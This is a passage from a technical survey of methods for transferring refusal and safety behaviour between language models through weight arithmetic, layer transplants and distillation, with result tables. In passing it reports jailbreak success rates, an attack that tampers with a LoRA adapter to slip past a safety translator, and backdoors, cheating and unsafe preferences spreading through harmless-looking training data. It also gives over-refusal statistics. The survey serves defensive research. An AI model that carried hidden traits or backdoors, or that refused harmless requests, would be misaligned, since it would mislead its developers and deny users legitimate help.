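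A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, with weights $(-1, 1)$. It computes the same function as the first network did before safety training, but adding $(2, 0)$ to its weights gives $(1, 1)$.

| Network | Score on a harmful request | Score on a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Either network before safety training | 0 | −1 |
| First network after safety training | 2 | −1 |
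| Second network with the difference added unchanged | 2 | 1 |
| Second network with the difference reordered to (0, 2) | 2 | −1 |

Adding the weight difference unchanged raised the weight on the wrong unit, so the second network now refuses every request. The transfer would get a perfect score on a test that counted only successful attacks.

The $n$ units of a hidden layer can appear in $n!$ orders, and nothing makes two separate pretraining runs arrive at the same one. The runs may not even learn the same set of units. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing arrangement, which is why sharing a pretrained model matters much more for this transfer than sharing an architecture.

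If the models have different widths, their weight matrices have different shapes, so the addition is undefined. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) points out that padding or projecting the smaller matrix doesn't preserve the effect of the update. If one model has more layers, the extra layers have no counterpart in the other.

### Restoring safety lost in fine-tuning

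Fine-tuning a chat model for a new task often weakens its refusals, even if the training data are harmless. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) proposed a method called RESTA to restore them. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on each of five harmless datasets, which covered Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, programming and mathematics. They then added a safety weight difference, scaled by half, to each fine-tuned model.

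To isolate safety, the researchers trained a deliberately unsafe copy of the chat model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracted the copy's weights from the original's. Subtracting the pretrained model's weights instead would also have captured everything the chat model had learned about being helpful.

GPT-4 judged the answers to CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions. The original chat model gave unsafe answers to 2.2% of them. Fine-tuning all the weights raised the average rate across the five tasks to 22.2%, and RESTA reduced it to 4.7%, undoing 87% of the increase. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter, raised the rate to 33.6%. RESTA reduced that to 13.2%, undoing 65% of the increase.

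The 100 questions used to derive the safety difference came from CatQA itself, which favours the method. However, RESTA did even better on HarmfulQA, whose categories don't overlap with CatQA's, recovering 74% of the lost safety after LoRA and practically all of it after full fine-tuning. It did worse on Chinese translations of CatQA, where the LoRA-tuned models went only from 55.1% to 37.8%, compared with 15.3% for the original chat model. Task performance fell by an average of 2.4% with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning.

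These tests used plainly worded harmful questions, and every recipient had been fine-tuned directly from the donor. RESTA therefore restored safety behaviour the models had once learned. Bhardwaj and colleagues left transfer between different language models to future work.

In *EnchTable*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to models that other developers had already fine-tuned. The method doesn't require access to the recipient's training data, but it does need the pretrained model the recipient was built from and a safe donor with the same architecture. The table compares their method with their own run of RESTA. Rates of unsafe answers are averages over four sets of harmful questions, and task scores cover coding, mathematics or medicine as appropriate. All figures are percentages.

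| Recipient | Unsafe, no defence | Unsafe, RESTA | Unsafe, EnchTable | Task, no defence | Task, RESTA | Task, EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B for coding | 80.2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 67.4 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3-8B for mathematics | 47.1 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 59.7 | 44.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3-8B for medicine | 10.9 | 23.3 | 0.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B for coding | 32.4 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 68.3 | 66.2 | 72.6 |
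| Mistral-7B, tested on coding | 64.8 | 64.5 | 15.0 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 43.6 |

(The paper prints 8.3% for the undefended medical model, but its four component figures average 10.9%.)

EnchTable clearly gives the better balance of safety and ability, although RESTA matches its safety on the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 coding models. The procedure generalises across architectures, as the paper argues from its Qwen and Mistral results, but each architecture needs its own safety difference, so nothing the Llama donor learned was transferred to Qwen or Mistral.

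The researchers also tried ten jailbreaks, most of them fixed rewordings such as role-play, slang or appeals to authority. When an attack misrepresented the purpose of the request, the coding and mathematics models gave unsafe answers over 80% of the time. EnchTable reduced this to between 25% and 45%, compared with roughly 60% for the safety-trained Llama model. Doing better than the safety-trained model could be a sign that the models also refuse harmless requests.

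### Adding chat and safety training after a change of language

The same arithmetic can add safety training to a model that never had it. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They then added the difference in weights between Meta's chat and pretrained versions of Llama-2. This difference includes both safety training and general conversational skill.

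GPT-3.5 judged the safety of answers to 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven risk categories. When the researchers fine-tuned the Chinese model on about 80,000 ordinary instructions, an average of 21.4% of its answers were rated unsafe. Adding the chat difference instead reduced this to 6.1%, and doing both reduced it to 3.4%. The improvement was largest for prompts about insults, where the rate fell from 66.0% with ordinary fine-tuning alone to 7.5% with both.

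Giving Meta's chat model the same Chinese training resulted in a rate of 7.9%. Adding the chat difference at the end therefore preserved more safety than starting from the chat model, probably because the later training erased some of what the chat model had learned. Huang and colleagues couldn't build a comparison model that received Meta's kind of safety training directly in Chinese because Meta's training data were not available, so the recovered share can't be calculated.

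Adding the difference can also transfer unwanted behaviour, such as a tendency to answer in English. A different Chinese version of Llama had an average unsafe rate of 0.7% with the full chat difference, but only 20.9% of its answers to the safety prompts were in Chinese, and most of the rest were in English. At half strength, 99.9% of the answers were in Chinese, but the unsafe rate rose to 16.2%. Fine-tuning the model on Chinese instructions before adding the half-strength difference avoided this trade-off. Every answer was then in Chinese and the unsafe rate was 0.4%, though the fine-tuned model's rate was only 1.7% even without the difference.

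Huang and colleagues repeated the addition with a Korean descendant of Llama-2 and with Breeze-7B, a Chinese descendant of Mistral-7B. As in the main experiment, the chat difference added to each model came from that model's own ancestor. Breeze's vocabulary differs in size from Mistral's, so they left out the first and last layers, which depend on the vocabulary, and added the rest at half strength. These tests measured only instruction following, which improved in both models.

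### Strength and interference

Increasing the strength often improves safety, but only up to a point. When Bhardwaj and colleagues varied the strength on their Chinese-tuned Llama, safety rose to the level of the original chat model by about $\alpha = 1$, with little loss of task performance. When Wu and colleagues increased the strength on the Llama-3 coding model, unsafe answers fell to a minimum and then became more common again, while coding scores fell throughout. A large enough addition seems to disrupt the recipient's refusals along with its other abilities.

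RESTA's two failures in the EnchTable comparison seem to come from adding the weight difference at the wrong strength. On Mistral, the coding score stayed exactly the same and safety barely changed, as if the addition had been too weak to matter. On the medical model, safety and medical knowledge both got worse, as if it had been too strong. A fair comparison depends on tuning the strength, and *SafeMERGE* (2025) tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 when it rebuilt RESTA for its own comparison.

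EnchTable instead sets the strength from the size of the two differences:

$$\alpha = \beta\,\frac{\lVert \tau_R \rVert}{\lVert \tau_{\text{safe}} \rVert}, \qquad \beta = 0.1.$$

This initially makes the safety difference a tenth as large as the difference from the recipient's own fine-tuning. The method then reduces the safety difference further in layers where the two overlap. It splits each layer's difference into singular directions, which are pairs of an input pattern and the output pattern it produces, and calculates an interference score $s$ from the most important ones. It then multiplies the layer's safety difference by $e^{-s}$.

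For a layer in which each difference has just one singular direction, the score simplifies to

$$s = |a\,b|\,(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2),$$

if the norm in the paper's formula adds up absolute values. Here $a$ and $b$ are the cosines between the two output patterns and between the two input patterns, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the sizes of the differences. If the two kinds of training respond to unrelated inputs, $b$ is zero and the safety difference keeps its full size, even if both affect the same outputs. With $a = b = 0.5$ and sizes that add up to 2, the score is 0.5 and the layer keeps 61% of its safety difference. The score ignores signs, so it also penalises overlap where the two changes reinforce each other.

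Wu and colleagues also replaced the donor with its linear approximation while training the unsafe copy, so that the resulting difference would suit the assumption that effects add up. They report that both this linear training and the scaling are necessary. On the coding model, unsafe answers fell to 2.9% with both, but stayed at 63.7% without the linear training and 80.6% without the scaling.

The version without scaling had exactly the same coding scores as the untouched model and almost the same unsafe rate. The unscaled difference was probably too small to have any effect, in which case scaling helped mainly by enlarging it. The linear training can't be strictly necessary, since RESTA reached a 2.0% unsafe rate on the same model with an ordinary difference, though it lowered coding scores more.

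Another way to reduce interference is to remove some of the recipient's own weight changes. DARE, which Bhardwaj and colleagues combined with RESTA, sets a random share $p$ of these changes to zero and divides the rest by $1-p$ to keep the expected total the same. With $p = 0.3$, DARE lowered the unsafe rate on CatQA only from 13.2% to 12.2% after LoRA and from 4.7% to 4.3% after full fine-tuning.

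### Transplanting whole layers

If two differences interfere when added, a developer can instead use just one of them in each layer. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B separately for Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, producing a language expert for each. They also trained a safety expert from each base model on 2,000 English safety examples. They then replaced some of the language experts' layers with the safety expert's.

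To choose the layers, they measured how far training had moved each one from the common base, relative to the layer's size. They divided each expert's figures by their total, so that every layer had a share of that expert's change:

$$n_l = \frac{\lVert \theta_l - \theta_{0,l} \rVert}{\lVert \theta_{0,l} \rVert}, \qquad p_l = \frac{n_l}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

The researchers took the layer from the expert with the larger share, or averaged the two experts' weights if the shares differed by no more than 0.001. This method compares weight changes, although a review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, describes the selection as an analysis of activations. In Llama, safety training had mostly changed the middle layers, and language training the lowest and highest ones, though the pattern was less clear for Bengali and Swahili. A small change in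 the right place can have a large effect, so the size of a change is only a rough guide to its importance.

The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers across the four languages on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages. The judge is Qwen3Guard, which agreed with human labels 85.5% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the study's other judge.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
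|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Language training only | 37.8 | 32.3 |
| Language and safety training together | 26.0 | 25.8 |
| Weight differences added | 23.0 | 25.7 |
| Layers transplanted | 18.7 | 21.5 |
| English safety training only | 16.0 | 21.6 |

The native defence here is training on language and safety data together. Relative to this baseline, the transplant has a recovered share of about 1.6 on Llama and 1.7 on Qwen, so it beat joint training on both models. On Qwen, however, it did little more than undo the damage from language training.

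The results also leave unclear what the language experts contributed. On Llama, language training lowered the average scores on multilingual knowledge and mathematics, and the transplanted model scored below the base model on both. The experts may write more fluently in their languages, which these benchmarks don't measure. Judging by the benchmarks, though, a developer could have given the base model only English safety training.

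The transplant did not make Qwen safer in Swahili. Its unsafe rate was 27.9% with language training alone and 29.9% after the transplant. The safety expert had a rate of 31.4%, compared with 27.2% for the base model, so it had no safety improvement in Swahili to transfer. The judges are also unreliable in Swahili. The study's other judge labelled 73.4% of the language expert's answers unsafe, while Qwen3Guard labelled 27.9% unsafe, and the two agreed with human labels only 64% and 70% of the time.

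Safety training in English may fail to carry over to other languages because a model processes harm differently in different languages. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, looked for the units in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These units overlapped less between English and low-resource languages than between widely used languages. Their method needs no donor model because it transfers safety between languages within one model, editing the weights of such units so that harmful prompts in a low-resource language produce activations like those for harmful English prompts.

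### Models that were pretrained separately

Several recent methods try to do without the shared ancestor. The most direct one reverses the unit-swapping problem. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) looks for the reordering $\pi$ that best matches the units of one pretrained model to those of another, then applies it to the weight difference $\tau$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_B + \alpha\,\pi(\tau).$$

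In the two-unit example, the reordering would turn $(2, 0)$ into $(0, 2)$ and fix the transfer completely. Developers need to find the reordering only once for each pair of models and can then use it for any number of weight differences. It works best if the two models have learned nearly the same units, which is uncertain for models trained on different data.

*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) also concerns models with the same architecture and different pretraining. It uses the signs of gradients to mask parts of the difference instead of looking for a reordering. Masking can remove changes that would do harm in the wrong unit, but it can't move useful changes to the right one. In a large network, enough of the remaining changes may still push in a helpful direction. Applying the same mask to a random difference would show how much of the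 benefit came from the donor.

For models of different widths, *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* defines an update by its effect on the source model's internal representations and tries to reproduce that effect in the recipient. This makes the problem similar to mapping activation directions between models.

These three methods are designed for fine-tuned tasks in general, so success with them would not establish that refusal transfers too.

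*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) trains a translator, NeWTral, that turns an unsafe LoRA adapter into a safer one. An adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W + BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are much smaller matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 32, $A$ and $B$ together contain about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. NeWTral repairs the adapter but does not move it to a separately pretrained model.

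Adapters complicate weight arithmetic because the model uses only the product $BA$. Reversing the sign of both matrices, for example, leaves the update unchanged, so a developer who wants to subtract an adapter must reverse only one of them. More generally, for any invertible matrix $G$ of the right size,

$$BA = (BG)(G^{-1}A),$$

so many different pairs of matrices give the same update. NeWTral translates $A$ and $B$ separately, which gives an attacker some freedom. In one of the paper's tests, a publisher who has downloaded the translator optimises an adapter so that the translated matrices multiply to the original unsafe update, whatever each looks like on its own. The paper argues that such tampering is detectable because it runs against the direction in which real safety training moves an adapter.

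## Training one model on another's safe answers

In distillation, a donor model (usually called the teacher) answers a set of prompts, and a developer trains the recipient (the student) to reproduce the answers. To pass on safety behaviour, the donor may write short refusals, careful safe answers or long passages of reasoning about a policy. Any language model can learn from text, so the two models don't need matching weights, as they would for transferring a weight difference. The donor can have any architecture, and a developer can collect its answers with only API access.

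### Copying text or copying probabilities

The usual method trains the recipient on text that the donor has written and a filter has accepted. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_D(\cdot \mid x)}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}\{\varphi(x,y)=1\}\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the donor's answer, $\theta$ stands for the recipient's weights and $\varphi$ is 1 if the filter accepts the answer. This is the loss of instruction tuning with the donor as the author.

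If the donor's word probabilities are available, the recipient can learn to match all of them at every position $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sum_w p_D(w \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p_D(w \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(w \mid x, y_{<t})}\right].$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both models give every token the same probability. Without a filter, and averaged over an unlimited number of donor answers, the two losses differ only by a constant, so the same recipient minimises both. But a single example provides more information when it includes the donor's probabilities. If a donor opens its reply with "Sorry" 70% of the time, "I" 25% and "Sure" 5%, one written answer contains only one of these words, while the probabilities cover all three. Matching probabilities requires access to the donor's scores and a compatible vocabulary,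 as proxy-tuning does, so training on a closed model's answers usually means using only its text.

### One thousand examples of reasoning about a policy

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a small set of safety examples for reasoning models. They collected 40,961 distinct harmful requests from 18 sources, used GPT-4o to sort them into eight categories and wrote a policy for each category. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, each request with the relevant policy, and it generated its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the researchers reduced these to 1,000 by removing examples from the most common categories and sources. The finished examples leave out the policy, so the recipient has to learn to recall the rules itself.

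The recipients were five smaller models that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's output to make them reason. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard judged unsafe and the average score on five reasoning tests, before and after training on STAR-1.

| Recipient | Unsafe, four test sets | Unsafe, WildJailbreak only | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 64.2 → 9.7 | 46.8 → 15.2 | 44.2 → 43.0 |
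| Qwen 7B | 54.6 → 6.7 | 50.0 → 12.4 | 60.4 → 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 44.3 → 5.4 | 46.8 → 7.2 | 56.3 → 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 35.5 → 4.4 | 40.0 → 7.2 | 70.2 → 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 31.6 → 3.9 | 41.6 → 6.4 | 74.8 → 76.1 |

These are large gains for 1,000 examples, and the recipients ended up safer than the donor. In *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), R1 gave unsafe answers to 37.2% of WildJailbreak prompts. The comparison is reasonable because the two papers' WildJailbreak figures for the undefended recipients agree to within about five points. R1 wrote the candidate answers for STAR-1 with a policy in its prompt, and GPT-4o rejected 94% of them, so the recipients learned only from R1's best answers. The selection mattered a lot. After training on 1,000 lower-scoring examples, the two smallest models still gave unsafe answers 24.0% and 16.1% of the time.

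The main drawback was over-refusal, probably because every request in STAR-1 is harmful. Two of the trained models refused an average of 31% of harmless XSTest requests. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as similar but harmless ones, which R1 then answered. Adding these examples reduced over-refusal to 22%, but unsafe answers rose from 6.0% to 9.7%.

### Donors less safe than the recipient

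SafeChain is a much larger dataset with a weaker donor. Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, half of them harmless, and had R1-70B answer each one five times. R1-70B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. The researchers kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five answers safe, then picked one of the five at random, which left 40,000 examples.

This rule leaves few examples of the prompts that matter most, which are those the donor often fails to refuse. If the donor answers a prompt safely with probability $\alpha$, the prompt stays in the dataset with probability $\alpha^5$, which is 77% for $\alpha = 0.95$ but only 8% for $\alpha = 0.6$.

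On WildJailbreak, SafeChain reduced unsafe answers from 50.4% to 38.8% for the 7B reasoning model and from 51.2% to 37.2% for the 8B one, without lowering their scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Training on GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts reduced the unsafe rates to 3.2% and 2.8%, but lowered LiveCodeBench scores from 39.3% to 14.5% and from 40.4% to 17.4%.

GPT-3.5's answers contain no long reasoning, so training on them may have made the recipient models safer mainly by teaching them to skip it. When Jiang and colleagues forced the original models to skip their reasoning, without further training, unsafe answers fell to 10.8% and 3.2%. Much of the safety that seemed to transfer from GPT-3.5 could therefore be achieved without a donor model.

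SafeChain made some newer models less safe. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on it, unsafe answers to StrongREJECT's plainly worded requests rose from 4.5% to 39.0%. R1-70B had a rate of 44.7% in Jiang and colleagues' tests, so the recipient acquired most of the donor's weakness, even though every training answer had passed the filter. (Lee and colleagues name the full-size R1 as the donor, but the SafeChain paper describes using R1-70B.)

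Another result suggests that fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause. Lee and colleagues average three unsafe-answer rates and the over-refusal rate into one score, where lower is better. Qwen3-8B scored 19.6% before training. Training on its own answers, selected by the same all-five rule, raised the score to 21.3%, while training on SafeChain raised it to 29.4%.

Ordinary distillation of reasoning ability also transfers refusal behaviour poorly. R1 gave unsafe answers to 15.3% of StrongREJECT requests, but the six smaller models trained on its output did so for between 44.7% and 80.8%. Five of them started from pretrained or mathematics models, so they had little safety training of their own. The sixth, R1-70B, started from a safety-trained Llama chat model, and a judge model rated the Llama model's answers safer more often than R1-70B's.

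However, all six gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of these requests when they had to skip their reasoning. They seem to have had some ability to refuse, which the reasoning style they learned from R1 often overrode. For the smallest models, some of those safe answers may have been too poor to be harmful.

### Text that suits the recipient

Donor text works better when it has the same form as the recipient's usual answers. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the reasoning from STAR-1 and training models on the answers alone. Three reasoning models then gave unsafe answers more often than when trained on the full examples (45.9% against 9.7% for the 1.5B model, 20.8% against 6.7% for the 7B and 10.5% against 5.4% for the 8B). Three ordinary chat models did slightly better without the reasoning. The Llama chat model, for example, gave unsafe answers 2.3% of the time without it and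 8.6% with it.

Even text in the right form can differ from what the recipient would have written. Perplexity measures this difference from the probabilities that the recipient gives to the $n$ tokens of an example:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

A perplexity of 2 means the recipient is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, STAR-1 has a perplexity of 7.35, compared with 1.55 for examples the model wrote itself.

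ThinkSafe, a method by Lee and colleagues, trains the recipient on safety examples it wrote itself. A frozen copy of the recipient receives each harmful prompt with an instruction saying that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse. The copy writes its reasoning and a refusal, and Llama Guard 3 filters out unsafe results. The training examples omit the instruction, so the recipient learns to refuse without it. The copy answers harmless prompts normally. Because no donor writes any of the text, ThinkSafe is a good native defence to compare with training on donor-written text.

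The theoretical case for self-written text starts from the recipient's original distribution $p$. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one of its answers passes the filter, and let $p^+ = p/\alpha$ be the distribution over the answers that do. For any other source $r$ of accepted answers,

$$\text{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log\alpha + \text{KL}(r \,\|\, p^+).$$

The first term is the smallest change that would make the model give only accepted answers. The second is zero only when $r = p^+$, so any donor whose answers are distributed differently changes the recipient more than necessary. For a model that answers a request safely a quarter of the time, the smallest change is $-\log 0.25$, or about 1.39. The refusal instruction makes safe answers easier to collect, but it also moves the examples away from $p^+$. Lee and colleagues therefore prove an advantage over a donor only under a condition on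 the size of this shift. A smaller change doesn't guarantee better safety or reasoning.

Self-written text generally gave better results, but not uniformly. "Unsafe" in the table is the average over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and all figures are percentages. R1-8B is the 8B reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

| Training data | Author of the text | Qwen3-4B: unsafe | Over-refusal | Reasoning | R1-8B: unsafe | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
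|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8 | 0.8 | 74.5 | 52.0 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| SafeChain | R1-70B | 41.5 | 2.0 | 73.9 | 44.4 | 1.6 | 64.1 |
| STAR-1 | R1 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 74.6 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| ThinkSafe | The recipient | 5.8 | 2.8 | 77.2 | 24.9 | 1.6 | 67.6 |

With ThinkSafe as the native defence, STAR-1 has a recovered share of about 0.2 on Qwen3-4B and 1.4 on R1-8B. R1-8B had already learned from R1, so R1's text may have suited it better.

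Lee and colleagues' figures for STAR-1 probably understate what the dataset can do. They report that the 7B reasoning model gave unsafe answers to 47.9% of StrongREJECT requests after training, while Wang and colleagues report 1.0%. Wang and colleagues updated all the weights, whereas Lee and colleagues trained small adapters, which may not have learned enough from 1,000 examples. ThinkSafe's results may also benefit from the use of Llama Guard 3 both to filter the training data and to judge the harmful-request tests.

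Swapping data between two models of similar size gives a fairer comparison. Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5B model trained on R1's output each wrote ThinkSafe-style examples, and each then learned from the other's. Qwen's text lowered the 1.5B model's safety average by 14.3 points, while the model's own text lowered it by only 8.0. Both models got worse at reasoning after the swap, and Qwen lost 22.6 points. In this experiment, a mismatch in style damaged reasoning but didn't prevent safety from transferring.

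Lee and colleagues also tried training the recipient on harmless prompts to match its own original full probabilities instead of text. On Qwen3-0.6B, this lowered the safety average from 29.7% to 26.4% and raised the reasoning score from 44.0% to 45.5%. Because the probabilities came from the recipient rather than a donor, the result doesn't show that matching a donor's probabilities is safer than copying its text.

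### Refusals that made models less safe

Distillation can fail even when the donor is safer than the recipient. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o1-mini answer about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three open models on the answers. They tested the models on MultiJail, which has 3,150 prompts in ten languages, and used GPT-4o as the judge. The donor, o1-mini, had an attack success rate of 3.1%.

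| Recipient | ASR before | All donor answers | Simple refusals only | GSM8K before | GSM8K, all answers | GSM8K, simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

All three models became less safe when trained on the full set, though Llama's change was not statistically significant over repeated runs. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of an adapter gave a similar result (19.8%). Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe.

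Zhang and colleagues suspected that the donor's more nuanced answers were making recipients less safe. A judge model classed 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, such as careful discussions of sensitive history or of unsafe role-play. A boundary answer can be safe but still teach a recipient to engage with harmful prompts. Training without these answers made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally, but Gemma was still less safe than before training. Removing the answers also reduced the amount of training, so a random set of the same size would have been a useful control. The experiment did not measure over-refusal, which training only on short refusals could easily increase.

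Some of the increase in harmful answers may have come from better language skills. Before training, 87% of Qwen's Swahili answers were invalid, meaning incoherent or irrelevant. Afterwards, fewer answers were invalid and more were unsafe. A model that cannot write a coherent Swahili answer is safe because it lacks the skill to write a harmful one. Training on the donor's text may have given Qwen that skill without teaching it to refuse often enough to compensate.

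Zhang and colleagues also cite an anonymous conference submission which found that matching a donor's probabilities harms safety even more than copying its text. They could not test this because OpenAI did not provide o1-mini's probabilities.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a recipient picks up a donor's trait from data the donor generated, even though the data are unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the basic experiment, in which a system prompt gives the donor a preference for cats, the donor continues sequences of numbers, and a recipient trained only on those numbers sometimes develops the same preference.

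A simplified version of the theory shows why shared starting weights would matter. Suppose the donor's weights are $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change that produced the trait, and the recipient starts at $\theta_0$. On any unrelated text, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ holds the sensitivity of each output to each weight. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the recipient's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, with $\eta$ the step size. The overlap of this change with $\Delta$ is

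$$\eta\,\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Such a step therefore cannot move the recipient away from the donor's trait, whatever the text is about. A recipient with different starting weights has different sensitivities $J'$, and the overlap $\eta\,\Delta^{\top}J'^{\top}J\Delta$ can be positive or negative. The shared ancestor helps here for much the same reason as in weight arithmetic.

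Experimental results mostly fit this picture, but a shared start isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) passed animal preferences between small pretrained models through number sequences. The table shows the share of runs in which the recipient's preference exceeded that of every control, and the median gain in those runs. All rows except the last are for Pythia models.

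| Relation between donor and recipient | Runs above every control (%) | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18 | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. When the researchers replaced the Pythia donors' sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. For OLMo, 5% to 36% remained.

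Among larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B and found a weak effect across families. A Qwen recipient named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama recipient named it in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers. The paper also cites work in which traits passed between model families through ordinary language. This finding is more relevant to safety distillation, where the donor writes sentences instead of numbers.

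Checking the content of training text gives limited protection against passing on unwanted traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a donor model's preference for dolphins passed to a recipient trained on the donor's faithful paraphrases. The effect was about as strong when the text contradicted the preference (18.1 points) as when it was unrelated (19.1 points). These tests used the same model as donor and recipient.

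Nontrivial traits can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a Qwen model to cheat in a chess environment, then trained another copy on number sequences the steered model had generated. The copy tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training and at most 7.3% for controls trained on numbers from unsteered or randomly steered donors. Another recipient partly acquired a backdoor that made its donor answer in French when a prompt contained a female name.

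*Mechanist* (2026) reports the result closest to safety distillation. A recipient model was trained only on safe data written by a donor model that preferred unsafe answers. It then gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of laboratory-safety questions that combined text and images, compared with 20.3% before training and 18.3% after training on a regular donor's safe data. The visible content of both datasets was safe, so a developer who checked only the training answers could have missed the problem.

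None of these experiments tested whether a tendency to refuse can pass through unrelated text. The traits that Dubiński and colleagues list from earlier work include favourite animals, choice of language, sycophancy and malice, and their own experiments add skills, the backdoor and cheating. Refusal could plausibly pass between closely related models in the same way, but recognising disguised requests is more complicated than preferring a particular animal. A donor from the recipient's own family may write text that suits the recipient better, but it may also pass on unwanted traits more strongly, so developers need to test the donor's general behaviour as well as its safe answers.

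### A weak donor and a stronger recipient

Safety training would be cheaper if a small model could teach a large one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied this idea on general tasks by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. The kind of errors in the labels mattered as much as their number. The strong model often learned the correct pattern despite random errors, but when the errors came from an actual weak model, it often improved at first and then began to copy them.

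This suggests that a donor's failures are worse for safety when they are concentrated in one kind of request than when they are scattered. Suppose two donors each answer 100 of 1,000 harmful requests. If the first donor's failures are scattered, the recipient still sees many refusals of every kind of request. If the second donor's failures are all role-play jailbreaks, the recipient is consistently trained to treat role-play as an exception.

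*Trust Functions* (2026) tries to remove such errors before training. It trains a small predictor on the weak donor's internal representations to estimate which labels are correct, then keeps only the most trustworthy ones. The reported gains are in task performance, so they don't show that the method would catch a missed jailbreak. Also, a predictor can learn only from the kinds of error in its own labelled examples.

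The data swap in the ThinkSafe experiments is a small test of a weaker donor in which the researchers also measured safety. The donor, a 1.5B model trained on R1's output, was less safe than Qwen3-1.7B and worse at reasoning, with a reasoning average of 53.8% against 64.9%. Training Qwen on the donor's text lowered Qwen's average by 22.6 points, which would put it at about 42%, well below the donor's. A weak donor may therefore be more useful for selecting safe answers, as Llama Guard does in ThinkSafe, than for writing them, because selection lets the recipient keep its own way of reasoning.

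## How the receiving model's own training limits a borrowed defence

Borrowed intent statements, warnings and refusal directions all rely on the receiving model to refuse. How readily it refuses depends on its own safety training, and two models with the same pretrained weights can differ a great deal.

### Naming the harm and answering anyway

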